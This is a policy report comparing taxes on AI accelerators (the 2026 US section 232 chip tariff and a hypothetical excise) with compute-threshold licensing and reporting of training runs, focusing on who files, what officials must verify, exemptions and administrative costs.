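# Taxing AI chips at fabs and ports or monitoring training runs in data centers: how each is administered and what it costs

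## Chips, training runs and what it costs to administer a rule

Companies train their largest artificial intelligence (AI) models on accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic that AI requires. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A training run, the process in which a model learns from data, can use tens of thousands of accelerators for months. A government that wants to slow the development of the most capable ("frontier") AI, or to raise revenue from it, can tax the chips or supervise the training runs.

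A chip levy is any tax on accelerators themselves. It may be an excise, which is a tax on a particular good that the maker or importer usually pays at first sale, removal or use. It may also be an import duty, such as the 25 percent tariff that the United States has charged on certain AI chips since January 2026. The rate can be a percentage of value (ad valorem) or a fixed sum per chip or per unit of performance. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) distinguishes the taxpayer, who legally owes the tax; the remitter, who files and sends it; and whoever bears the burden after prices adjust. A tax office deals only with the taxpayer and the remitter.

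Compute-threshold licensing requires a developer to get official permission to train or release a model if the training uses more than a set amount of computation, or "compute". Reporting is a weaker form, in which the developer must tell the government about the run but does not need permission. The European Union uses a reporting system that starts at 10^25 operations.

### Why hardware, and who makes it

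*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) argues for governing AI through hardware because chips are physical objects, while data, algorithms and finished models are files that people can easily copy. Large installations are easy to detect because of their size and power draw. Whoever holds a chip can exclude others from using it. Anyone can count chips and read their performance off a specification sheet. Very few firms make the critical parts. The paper predates most of the rules now in force, and some of its market figures are out of date, but the supply chain remains concentrated.

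Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are the leading designers of AI accelerators in the United States. Together with China's Huawei, they account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Several companies can be involved in designing one chip. Broadcom has long been Google's partner on the TPU, and Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs develops the Trainium chip with support from outside firms such as Marvell and Alchip, as Epoch AI notes. A statute that taxes "the maker" therefore has to specify which of them owes the tax.

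The four American designers send their designs to TSMC of Taiwan, a foundry, or contract manufacturer, that turns them into silicon wafers. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC controls about 90 percent of advanced fabrication worldwide. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML made when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. TSMC joins the processor and memory using a packaging process called CoWoS. It fabricates the processor roughly 16 weeks before the chip ships and packages it roughly 8 weeks before.

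AI accounts for a larger share of some of these inputs than others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that the four designers used about 80 to 85 percent of CoWoS packaging after TSMC expanded its capacity in 2025, while a separate Epoch AI estimate for that year is above 90 percent. The same four firms bought nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025. Yet they took only 11 or 12 percent of advanced processor wafers; the rest went into products such as phones, personal computers and networking equipment. Officials taxing AI chips at the foundry would therefore have to separate accelerators from many other chips, whereas nearly everything that leaves the packaging line is for AI.

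The packaged chip then goes to an assembler, which mounts it on a board and builds the board into a server with ordinary processors, cooling and network links. Epoch AI's component estimates don't include this step. If assembly takes place abroad, an importer of record brings the goods in and is legally responsible for the customs entry and the duty. The same accelerator may arrive as a bare chip, on a board or inside a finished server, and the invoice value differs in each case.

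Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's total in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. But the owners are often not the users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Google, by contrast, held more compute than any other company at the end of 2025, largely thanks to chips of its own design, by Epoch AI's count. When a company installs chips it designed in its own data centers, there is no outside sale price on which to base an ad valorem tax. Epoch AI has the same problem when it estimates costs, so it uses what Google probably pays suppliers such as Broadcom.

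### Measuring a chip and measuring a run

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, and the basic formula has four terms:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

Three of the terms are recorded outside the developer's company. Purchase records or rental contracts show the number of chips, the manufacturer publishes the peak speed, and a cloud provider's bills show the time. The share of peak speed that the chips actually reach appears mainly in the developer's own logs. It is always below 100% over a whole run, because chips spend some of the time waiting for data and for one another. The developer also knows which of the billed hours went to the run in question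 and which went to experiments.

A second way to count the operations in a training run is to calculate them from the model's architecture, the number of trainable weights, the volume of data and the number of passes over it. Each count can serve as a check on the other, though both rely on the developer's records. Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that methods for quantifying training compute were not yet fully standardized. They distinguished this from measuring hardware, which is what they meant when they called computing power easy to quantify. The levy is easier to administer in this respect because it needs only the hardware figure.

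US export controls measure chip speed by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. Bit length is included because chips work faster on shorter numbers. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones, scores 16,000 either way. A levy set per unit of performance could use the same scale. TPP is calculated from a chip's specifications, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can diverge from them. That may be tolerable for a tax, because every filer would use the same kind of specification sheet.

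A compute threshold applies to the total number of operations used in a training run. The developer estimates this total in advance or counts operations during the run, and legal duties begin once the figure exceeds the threshold. The total is easy to confuse with the rate, which is the number of operations per second. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and his successor revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, separately, on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that limit would need about eleven and a half days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations.

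Thresholds also become outdated. In the data that Sastry and colleagues used, training compute for notable models doubled about every six months from 2010 to early 2023. At that pace, compute grows tenfold in around twenty months, so a threshold that only one or two developers cross when legislators set it may soon cover many more. The agency would then have to process more filings or keep raising the threshold.

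### What the state must find out

| Rule | What triggers it | What the state must establish | Who can supply the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip levy | Sale, removal, use or import of an accelerator | That the chip exists, and its value or speed | Maker, importer, buyer |
| Reporting duty | A training run above the threshold | That the run took place, and its total FLOP | Developer, and in part the cloud provider |
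| Licence | A plan to train or release a model above the threshold | The size of the run and what the resulting model can do | Developer and outside testers, with certainty only once the model exists |

Licensing requires the most of officials because they need grounds for refusing a licence. The size of a training run gives them little basis for refusal. Sastry and colleagues call training compute a high-level proxy for capability, not a comprehensive assessment of it. If the law requires permission before training starts, the agency must also judge a model that does not exist yet. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its average error on its training task. These laws are much less reliable for predicting whether the model can do a particular task, such as helping to design a pathogen, which is what a licensing officer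 would want to know.

A levy can run into the same difficulty if the statute grants an end-use exemption, meaning relief that depends on what the buyer later does with the chip. The tax office can then no longer calculate the tax from the chip's existence and value alone. It also has to find out how the buyer uses the chip, perhaps years after the sale.

### The parts of administration and what they cost

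Under any rule, someone has to register the filers, measure the base (what the duty depends on), verify what filers declare, audit some of them later, and settle disputes.

Registration is easy when few firms handle the goods. A tax on chip designers could start by registering very few firms, while a tax at the border falls on every importer of record. It is less clear which firms to register for training runs, though the list also looks short. Faivre and Cen ask whether a firm that adjusts another company's finished model counts as a developer, and whether the answer should change if that model is free to download. They raise this as a problem for taxes on AI developers, but a licensing agency would face it too.

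An auditor can check a declared chip sale against the buyer's books, the shipping papers and the seller's invoice, which all describe the same transaction. There is less independent evidence for a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed arrangements in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that they relied on compute figures from the developers themselves, with no independent technical way to confirm them or to find undeclared runs. Auditing a chip importer a year later requires accounting skills and some knowledge of the product, while auditing a developer requires engineers who can reconstruct a run from logs, assuming the developer kept them. Importers dispute classification and value, which customs authorities have long experience handling, but developers may dispute which operations belong to a run at all.

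Each rule has an administrative cost, which is what the government spends on staff, systems, inspections and litigation, and a compliance cost, which is what firms spend to obey it, excluding the tax itself. If an importer pays $1 million in duty and $20,000 to the brokers and accountants who prepare the entries, its compliance cost is $20,000. Sastry and colleagues warn that a government file of commercially and strategically vital compute data may become a prime target for espionage, so an agency that collects such data also has to pay to guard it.

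The cost of administering a rule is separate from its wider economic effects. A levy may lead firms to buy fewer chips or build abroad, and a licence may delay a product, even if the paperwork costs almost nothing. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that taxes on compute would distort investment for as long as humans remain the main consumers of what the economy produces. Their argument is relevant to whether to have the tax, but has little bearing on how many officials are needed to collect it.

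### The claim for taxation, and the reply

Faivre and Cen argued in July 2026 that a tax on AI could be running fairly quickly, while oversight programs take years to build. Firms already know how to file and pay taxes, and governments already assess, collect, audit and enforce them. Tax authorities hold records on many AI companies and can compare new filings with old ones, and firms can hire accountants instead of building a compliance team from nothing. Because a tax puts a price on something measurable, legislators can also leave some contested questions about AI systems unresolved. Faivre and Cen say that AI oversight, by contrast, has to develop its audit and evaluation methods as it goes, with experts whom governments struggle to recruit. They illustrate the present scale with federal funding for fiscal year 2026, when Congress provided at least $55 million for AI research at the National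 Institute of Standards and Technology, with up to $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Faivre and Cen base their argument on general features of tax administration, not measured costs, and the taxes they work through fall on electricity, water, AI services, rented computing and profits rather than chips. Some of the argument applies well to chips, since customs entries and sales invoices for accelerators already exist. Their point about sparing small firms carries less weight, because chip designers and large importers are big companies, as are most developers near a high compute threshold. An excise would also need a legal definition of "accelerator" and someone to update it as designs change, and no existing tax office has either ready. Faivre and Cen also warn that firms restructure around technical cutoffs.

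A government can't learn from a chip levy what anyone is training. The tax record lists a buyer, a price and perhaps a speed, and as Sastry and colleagues pointed out, even a regulator who knows the location and ownership of large groups of chips can infer only so much about their use. Most chips are not used for frontier training. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 (the unit expresses computing capacity as a number of Nvidia H100 chips). Adding its median estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier laboratory brings the total to about 6 million, well under half. OpenAI also divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. All of those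 chips are taxable, which helps a government that only wants revenue, but one that wants to know about the next large run would still have to ask the developer.

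## The United States tariff on AI chips, collected at the port since January 2026

President Trump signed Proclamation 11002 on January 14, 2026, and the tariff took effect at 12:01 a.m. the next day. The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), relies on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports after the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. The duty is 25 percent of value and applies to a narrow group of advanced chips and to products that contain them.

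US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which collects duties at the border, sent importers and brokers the filing rules, *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, on the day of signing (CBP, 2026). CBP could use its existing import filings, which is the advantage that Faivre and Cen claim for taxes. But the tariff also started quickly partly because the government postponed the harder job of deciding how importers should prove who in the United States will use a chip, or for what. Seven of the nine new tariff codes depend on this, and neither document explains how to prove it.

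### What the filer declares

An importer or its customs broker first classifies the goods. The tariff covers three subheadings of the US tariff schedule: 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30. *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero* (Gastelum, 2026), written for clients of the customs broker Joffroy, explains that these take in computers' processing units, along with computer parts and accessories. Integrated circuits have their own heading, which the proclamation leaves out, so the tariff does not apply to an accelerator imported as a bare integrated circuit, but it can apply to the same accelerator on a board or in a server. The 25 percent rate applies to the value of the imported article, and CBP gives no method for separating the chip's share from the rest of the server.

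The filer next compares the chip with two bands. The first covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between processor and memory) between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The second covers chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s. A chip with a figure exactly on a limit is outside the band.

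The annex to the proclamation bases TPP on the highest speed the manufacturer claims for the chip. Nvidia's published specification for the H200 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes sparsity, which lets the chip skip some of the zeros in its calculations. The annex counts only dense calculations, which skip none, and this halves the speed to 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. A filer who used the 3,958 trillion figure would get a TPP of 31,664, place the chip outside both bands and pay no tariff.

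The same calculation from the manufacturers' published figures gives these results for three accelerators:

| Accelerator | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Inside the first band |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Inside the second band |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | About 8,000 | Outside both |

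The B200 is newer than the H200 and has more than twice its TPP, yet importers owe no duty on it. Gastelum stresses that both bands have upper limits, so a chip can fall outside the tariff because it is too fast or too slow. The law firm White & Case, in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, infers that the government drew the bands around the H200 and the MI325X because it expected those chips to pass through the United States on their way to China.

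These bands are so narrow that CBP has very few chip models to tax, and a manufacturer could avoid the tariff by slightly changing a chip's specifications. For example, an H200 variant with 5,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth would fall outside the first band. Faivre and Cen warn about this kind of restructuring around a cutoff.

The filer then declares one of nine headings. Heading 9903.79.01 is for goods that owe the duty, and 9903.79.02 is for goods in the three subheadings that fall outside the bands. Headings 9903.79.03 to 9903.79.09 are for chips inside the bands that will go to an exempt use. According to White & Case, everyone who imports under the three subheadings has to declare a heading, so the requirement also applies to importers of ordinary computer parts that contain no AI chip.

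In Gastelum's example, the duty on a $100,000 entry of covered chips is $25,000. CBP requires the filer to report the duty against heading 9903.79.01 and the value against the ordinary subheading, and to list any section 301 duty on the same goods first. Goods charged the chip tariff are not also charged the section 232 duties on steel, aluminum, copper or vehicles. Country of origin matters less than usual because the tariff applies to imports from every country and free-trade agreements give no relief from it.

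Some of CBP's instructions went out of date within six weeks. They explained how to claim relief from separate emergency tariffs. Trump ended those tariffs on February 24 after the Supreme Court ruled against them, according to JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency. Importers' software and brokers' checklists had to change again.

Through this process, customs learns the importer of record, the classification, the value, the country of origin and the declared heading. CBP's message does not require importers to attach a datasheet, list serial numbers or identify the building where the chips will run. A rack of B200s and an ordinary computer part can both enter under heading 9903.79.02, so officials could not use the tariff codes to count the newest AI chips entering the country.

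### Zones and refunds

A foreign-trade zone is a site inside the United States where a firm can store or process imported goods before paying duty. Firms often bring parts into a zone, assemble them and pay the finished product's rate when it leaves, which saves money if that rate is lower than the rate on the parts. The proclamation removes this saving for covered chips by requiring importers to admit them in "privileged foreign status", which fixes their classification and duty rate on admission, whatever the firm later builds with them.

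Importers can normally also claim drawback, a refund of duty on goods they later export, but the proclamation does not allow it. CBP therefore does not have to match export records to old import entries, and the government keeps the duty even on a chip that leaves the country within days.

### The seven exempt uses

The most valuable exemption, under heading 9903.79.03, is for data centers. It covers chips for a US facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load dedicated to AI training, inference (running finished models), simulation or synthetic data generation. To check a claim, a port officer would need to know how much power the facility will draw, how much of that demand is new, and how much of it serves AI instead of ordinary cloud computing. The officer has only the shipment and its customs entry, but this information is in utility contracts and the operator's plans.

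The definition gives no date after which load counts as new, and no rule for a campus that reaches 100 megawatts in stages. It may also be hard to apply at import, because the importer may be a server company that supplies data centers above and below the limit and has not yet decided which customer gets which machine. An 80-megawatt AI data center does not qualify under this heading, though its operator may be able to use another one.

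Heading 9903.79.04 exempts chips for repairs or replacement in the United States. It sets no limit on quantity and does not define "replacement". A new board that replaces a failed one clearly qualifies, but an operator replacing a whole hall of older accelerators with H200s could argue that the H200s qualify too.

The exemption for research and development, 9903.79.05, defines the term in three parts. The third covers any systematic application of knowledge toward producing useful materials, devices, services or methods, which describes training a new model fairly well. However, one clause of the annex limits the exemption to research "involving these chips", and it is unclear whether the chips must be the subject of the research or can simply be equipment used for it.

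For startups, which fall under 9903.79.06, the proclamation uses the securities-law definition of an "emerging growth company". The main test is annual revenue below about $1.2 billion, so some large firms qualify. The evidence that a user qualifies is in its accounts, which a supplier importing on its behalf may never have seen.

The next two exemptions cover uses outside data centers. Heading 9903.79.07 is for consumer electronics, a category that includes gaming, workstations and cars, and 9903.79.08 is for civil industrial uses such as factory robots. Few buyers would put an H200 in a games console or a robot, so these exemptions probably have little effect at present. They would matter much more if the government widened the bands to include cheaper chips.

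The tariff exempts public-sector applications under 9903.79.09 but doesn't define them. A machine owned by a federal agency presumably counts, but the text doesn't make clear whether a contractor's machine counts if it runs government work for part of the day. The Commerce Secretary can also exempt other uses that he thinks will strengthen the US technology supply chain.

The importer makes all seven claims on the day of entry, and CBP's message does not require the exempt use to continue for any set period.

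### How importers support a claim

The proclamation directs the Commerce Secretary to decide whether the tariff needs end-use certifications and to publish any such change in the Federal Register. White & Case found in January that the instructions did not specify how importers should support a claim for exemption. The firm pointed to a likely model in older customs rules on farm machinery, which require importers to keep and submit documents showing how the machinery is actually used. In August, Gastelum described the rate and the nine headings as unchanged, mentioned no official certificate and advised importers to prepare their own evidence.

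Brokers wrote their own forms. Deringer's *Semiconductor Articles Declaration* is for any client with goods in the three subheadings. The client ticks one box if the goods owe the 25 percent duty and another if they fall outside the bands or are otherwise exempt, in which case the client also writes in the tariff heading to use. The declaration can cover a single shipment or a whole year, and the client certifies it as true "to the best of my knowledge". It has no space for the chip's TPP or for a data center's name or electrical load. *Section 232 Import Duties*, from the broker Willson International, likewise leaves it to importers to confirm whether their goods are subject to the duty.

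An annual declaration works well for fixed product specifications, such as an H200's TPP, but less well for a chip's use, because identical shipments can go to different buyers. Gastelum treats each exemption as a separate claim about a particular line on a particular date. She recommends having the person who decides the use sign a statement before entry and keeping a specification sheet in the importer's customs file. In her experience, this evidence is often missing because the staff who know the use don't file entries. Joffroy sells help with such problems, so it has an interest in describing them as serious, but the division of labor she describes is plausible in any large firm.

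CBP can ask for the evidence later or carry out an audit. It completed 465 audits in fiscal year 2025, covering all kinds of goods, and collected $235.5 million from them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP updates customs enforcement statistics*. That is about $506,000 per audit, or roughly the duty on $2 million of covered servers. A false exemption claim on one large shipment could cost the government more than an average audit recovers, but an auditor would have to trace the servers to the building where they run to detect it.

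### Why chips for China pass through the United States

Since the tariff exempts most plausible American uses, it has mainly targeted chips that are imported and then re-exported. On January 15, the day the tariff began, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaced the Commerce Department's presumption that it would refuse licenses to send chips like the H200 to China. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now reviews applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s.

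The change applies only to exports from the United States, so a shipment straight from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of refusal. BIS also requires an independent laboratory to test the chips in the United States before export. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial interest in the sale. It tests a sample from each batch to confirm that the speed, memory and interconnect figures match the license application.

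An H200 for a Chinese customer therefore passes through the United States on its way from Taiwan to China. TSMC fabricates the processor in Taiwan, and an importer brings the finished product into the United States, declares it under heading 9903.79.01 and pays a 25 percent duty. The laboratory tests a sample, and the exporter ships the batch to China under its license. The exemptions for American data centers and other domestic uses do not apply, and the duty is not refunded on export because drawback is not available.

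White & Case connect this arrangement to Trump's earlier statement that licenses would depend on the United States receiving 25 percent of the sales. The duty comes close to that, but it applies to the value declared at import, which can differ from the price the Chinese customer pays. It is also separate from the 15 percent of China revenue that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had agreed to give the government, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

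The duty may not apply to chips that an importer tests inside a foreign-trade zone and then exports. It applies to goods that enter "for consumption", meaning for release into the domestic market, and a firm can normally export goods from a zone without entering them for consumption. Neither the proclamation nor CBP's message covers this case. White & Case assume that bringing chips in for testing triggers the duty.

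The export license makes this the easiest part of the tariff to check. An applicant has to tell BIS who will receive the chips, how many units it has shipped to American customers and whether the specifications have changed since launch. Shipments to China may not exceed half of the number shipped to American customers. If an importer had declared the same chips as equipment for an American data center, its two filings would contradict each other, and officials could discover this by comparing CBP's records with BIS's. For chips that stay in the country, officials have no export license records to compare with CBP's.

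BIS expected 100 more license applications a year, each taking 29.7 minutes, and estimated the total increase in paperwork at 28.3 hours, although those two figures multiply to 49.5 hours. Either total is tiny because the estimate covers only form-filling, not laboratory fees, extra freight or the buyer's screening of its own customers. The proclamation has no comparable estimate for the tariff.

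Few chips took this route at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on July 14 that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China also restricts the imports. It approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, but James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company had to keep most of the chips the US allows it, thought to be up to 100,000, outside the mainland.

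Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. If those chips went through the United States for testing, the importer owed the duty when they arrived there and can't reclaim it if Beijing refuses them.

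### Imports and revenue

A rough estimate of the duty for that quarter is $600 million, assuming a 25 percent rate on the full sale price of all $2.4 billion of chips in the Nvidia figure. The true amount could be lower, because declared import values may be below sale prices and Nvidia did not say how much of the total came from H200s. It could also be higher if some chips were taxed in that quarter but sold later. This revenue has presumably stopped since the November halt.

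Imports for domestic use are far larger, and importers have paid almost no tariff on them. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 "without meaningfully paying" the tariff. A 25 percent duty on all of these imports would have raised $35.8 billion.

The data-center exemption, which Hsiao credits for the difference, can explain only part of it. A server full of B200s falls outside both bands, so it enters free under heading 9903.79.02 regardless of who buys it or how small the data center is. It would remain untaxed even if the government cancelled the exemption. To collect close to $35.8 billion, the government would also have to widen the bands or replace them with a simple minimum.

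### The second phase

The proclamation describes the January tariff as a first step. Broader semiconductor tariffs may follow trade negotiations, with lower rates for companies that invest in American production. The proclamation also required the Commerce Secretary to report by July 1 on the market for data-center chips, so that the president could decide whether to change the tariff. The report was still unpublished when The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026) appeared in late August.

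Officials were by then discussing a much wider tax. POLITICO reported, citing eight unnamed sources, that the second phase could cover laptops, consoles, and servers and drop January's exemptions (relayed in Tom's Hardware, *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favored giving each company a duty-free quota based on the production it has committed to in the United States. In early September he announced that a broad tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American manufacturing (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*).

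Under a quota of this kind, CBP would have to keep a running balance of every company's duty-free imports across all ports, but would no longer need to know which building a server is going to. The Commerce Department would have to decide how much production each company had committed to and whether it was keeping that commitment. Under Taiwan's trade agreement with the United States, for example, chips enter duty-free up to 2.5 times a company's American capacity while it is building new plants, and up to 1.5 times once it has finished them, according to Tom's Hardware. The company with the plants may be TSMC while the importer is a server assembler, so someone would also have to allocate the quota between them.

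Washington had not announced the wider tariff by late November, Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chun, said in UDN's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅*. She expected no tariff on Taiwanese chips within the quota and at most 15 percent beyond it.

In November the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, proposed a separate set of tariffs on goods from 14 economies under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government respond to unfair foreign trade practices. The proposal exempts most AI hardware, including chips and servers, though technology from China would face an extra tariff of up to 10 percent, as Mint reported. Public comments close on January 5, hearings follow on January 25, and Greer has until March 11 to announce a final decision.

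The most prominent cost estimates come from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. In June it estimated that applying the 25 percent tariff to data centers would cost the US economy about $90 billion a year and put 243,000 jobs at risk. It assumed that computing equipment makes up 78 percent of data-center spending and that 80 percent of that equipment is imported. Multiplying those shares by the tariff rate gives an effective tax of 15.6 percent on building a data center. The Next Web points out that the 80 percent is an estimate, not a customs figure.

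*Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (CCIA, 2026), published in October, doubled CCIA's earlier estimate to about $180 billion a year and 474,000 jobs. The effective tax was still 15.6 percent, and the increase came largely from higher forecasts of data-center investment. Both estimates cover lost investment and output but not the cost of running the tariff, such as CBP's audits or brokers' fees. They also assume a duty on nearly all imported data-center computing equipment, which is broader than the January tariff.

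According to the October paper, the number of processing units imported from Mexico fell 9 percent between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose about three and a half times. A percentage duty on such goods raises more money from fewer machines, so the cost of processing entries falls relative to the revenue. CCIA wants the government to keep the data-center exemption but drop its 100-megawatt minimum. CBP would then no longer have to verify electrical load, though it would still have to establish that the servers had gone to a data center.

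## An excise on accelerator makers, worked through with existing excise rules

The January tariff applies only to a few chip models, and only when they cross the border. An excise could apply to every accelerator that a company sells or uses in the United States. The country has no such tax, and the best-known AI tax proposals of 2026 would not create one. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would put an excise on "systemically important AI activity". Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) describes this as a 50 percent tax, paid in stock, on AI companies with annual gross receipts of at least $200 million. Nvidia would owe the tax because it is a large AI company, but the amount would not be set per chip. By June, other members of Congress had turned to AI tokens and data-center energy, according to Roll Call's *Artificial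 intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists two taxes on chips: a computer equipment tax and a tariff or export fee. It names data center operators, importers and exporters as the payers, not chip makers.

Any account of an accelerator excise is therefore hypothetical. The natural starting point is chapter 32 of the Internal Revenue Code, which taxes the makers and importers of goods such as truck tires, fishing tackle and firearms. Congress would have to add accelerators to the chapter, define them and set a rate. Rules on liability, returns, refunds and valuation already exist, though Congress wrote them for simpler goods.

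### Who would owe the tax

Chapter 32 taxes fall on the manufacturer, producer or importer of an article. Under Treasury regulations, a manufacturer is anyone who makes a taxable article by changing the form of a material or by assembling two or more articles. TSMC changes the form of a material when it fabricates a chip and assembles articles when it packages one. The company that mounts the packaged chip on a board also assembles articles. Congress would have to specify in the statute which of these steps creates the taxable accelerator.

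Nvidia does none of this work itself. Under the regulations' rule for contract manufacturing, a company that supplies the materials and keeps title to them and to the finished article counts as the manufacturer, even though a contractor does the work. If TSMC buys its own silicon and sells Nvidia finished wafers, this rule does not make Nvidia the manufacturer of the processor. It might make Nvidia the manufacturer at the packaging stage, if Nvidia owns the processors and the memory that TSMC joins together. Liability would then depend on purchasing contracts, which the companies can rewrite. Congress could name the designer as the taxpayer instead, but for the TPU it would have to choose between Google and Broadcom.

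A bigger problem is that most of the manufacturing takes place in Taiwan. A chapter 32 tax becomes due when the maker or importer sells or uses the article in the United States. TSMC delivers its chips abroad, and many go to customers in other countries without being sold or used in the United States. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects most federal excises, can't enter a Taiwanese factory to count wafers, and it can't seize goods there if the company doesn't pay. Taiwan could charge an excise at the factory gate, but it would keep the money and the records. Making processors in Arizona would not necessarily help, because if TSMC packaged them in Taiwan, the finished accelerators would still reach American buyers as imports.

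The importer therefore owes the excise, but this is not always the company that owes the tariff. Customs charges the tariff to the importer of record. When that is a customs broker or other nominal importer, the excise regulations treat the beneficial owner of the goods as the importer. Suppose a Taiwanese assembler sells servers to an American cloud company. If the cloud company owns them when they land, it is the importer and owes the excise when it switches them on. If ownership passes later, the assembler or its American subsidiary is the importer and owes the excise when it makes the sale. An IRS examiner would need to read the sales contract to know which company owes the tax.

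A chip excise would likely have more than a handful of filers, because the importers would include server makers, cloud companies, distributors and anyone who buys a few machines from abroad. Congress could reduce the number of filers by letting designers register and prepay the tax on chips bound for the United States. Importers would then need proof that the designer had paid the tax on the particular chips in their servers, most likely a list of serial numbers.

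### The quarterly return

Companies report federal excises on Form 720, which is due a month after the end of each quarter. Those that owe more than a small amount also deposit the tax twice a month. For an accelerator excise, the IRS would need to add a line to the form and probably a worksheet, like the one companies already attach for taxes on ozone-depleting chemicals.

Take an importer that starts a quarter with no stock and brings in 20,000 accelerators. It sells 10,000 to American customers, exports 2,000, installs 3,000 in its own data center and keeps 5,000 in a warehouse. With a price of $35,000 each and a rate of 10 percent, the excise is $3,500 per chip. The auditor can work out the taxable number from records of goods moving in and out:

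taxable chips = opening stock + imports − closing stock − exports

The importer owes $45.5 million in tax on 13,000 chips. No tax is due on the 5,000 in the warehouse until the importer sells or uses them, whereas a tariff would have been due on all 20,000 at entry. An excise auditor therefore has to check stock as well as shipments. Current tariff codes are too broad to confirm how many chips were imported.

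The general rules for Form 720 would require the filer to keep its records for at least four years. For chips, these would need to include purchase invoices, model numbers, stock counts, sales, and the date the company first used any chip it kept. Serial numbers are not essential for a simple excise on large companies, but they become useful once some chips are exempt.

Exports require more records. The US Constitution forbids federal taxes on exported goods, so an accelerator excise, unlike the tariff, could not deny refunds on chips that leave the country. Existing rules let a manufacturer sell an article tax-free for export if it obtains proof of export within six months. If the tax has already been paid, the taxpayer can claim a credit or refund, or waive its claim in favor of the exporter. In the example, relief on the 2,000 exported chips is worth $7 million. The IRS would have to match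 those chips to an earlier tax payment before refunding it, since a company could otherwise claim refunds on chips that were never taxed. The tax on a board that enters the United States, goes to Mexico for assembly and returns inside a server might have to be refunded when the board leaves and paid again after it returns.

Sellers and buyers in certain tax-free domestic sales also register with the IRS, using Form 637. One exemption covers components that the buyer will build into another taxable article, so it would not cover accelerators sold to a server maker unless Congress taxed servers too. This is simpler for the IRS, which would collect the tax once and not have to follow the chip through assembly.

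### Chips that arrive inside servers

Under the federal tire tax, whoever imports a truck fitted with taxable tires counts as the importer of the tires, and the sale of the truck counts as the sale of the tires. A similar clause could make whoever imports a server liable for the tax on the accelerators in it. Unlike the January tariff, the excise would then treat bare chips and chips on boards alike.

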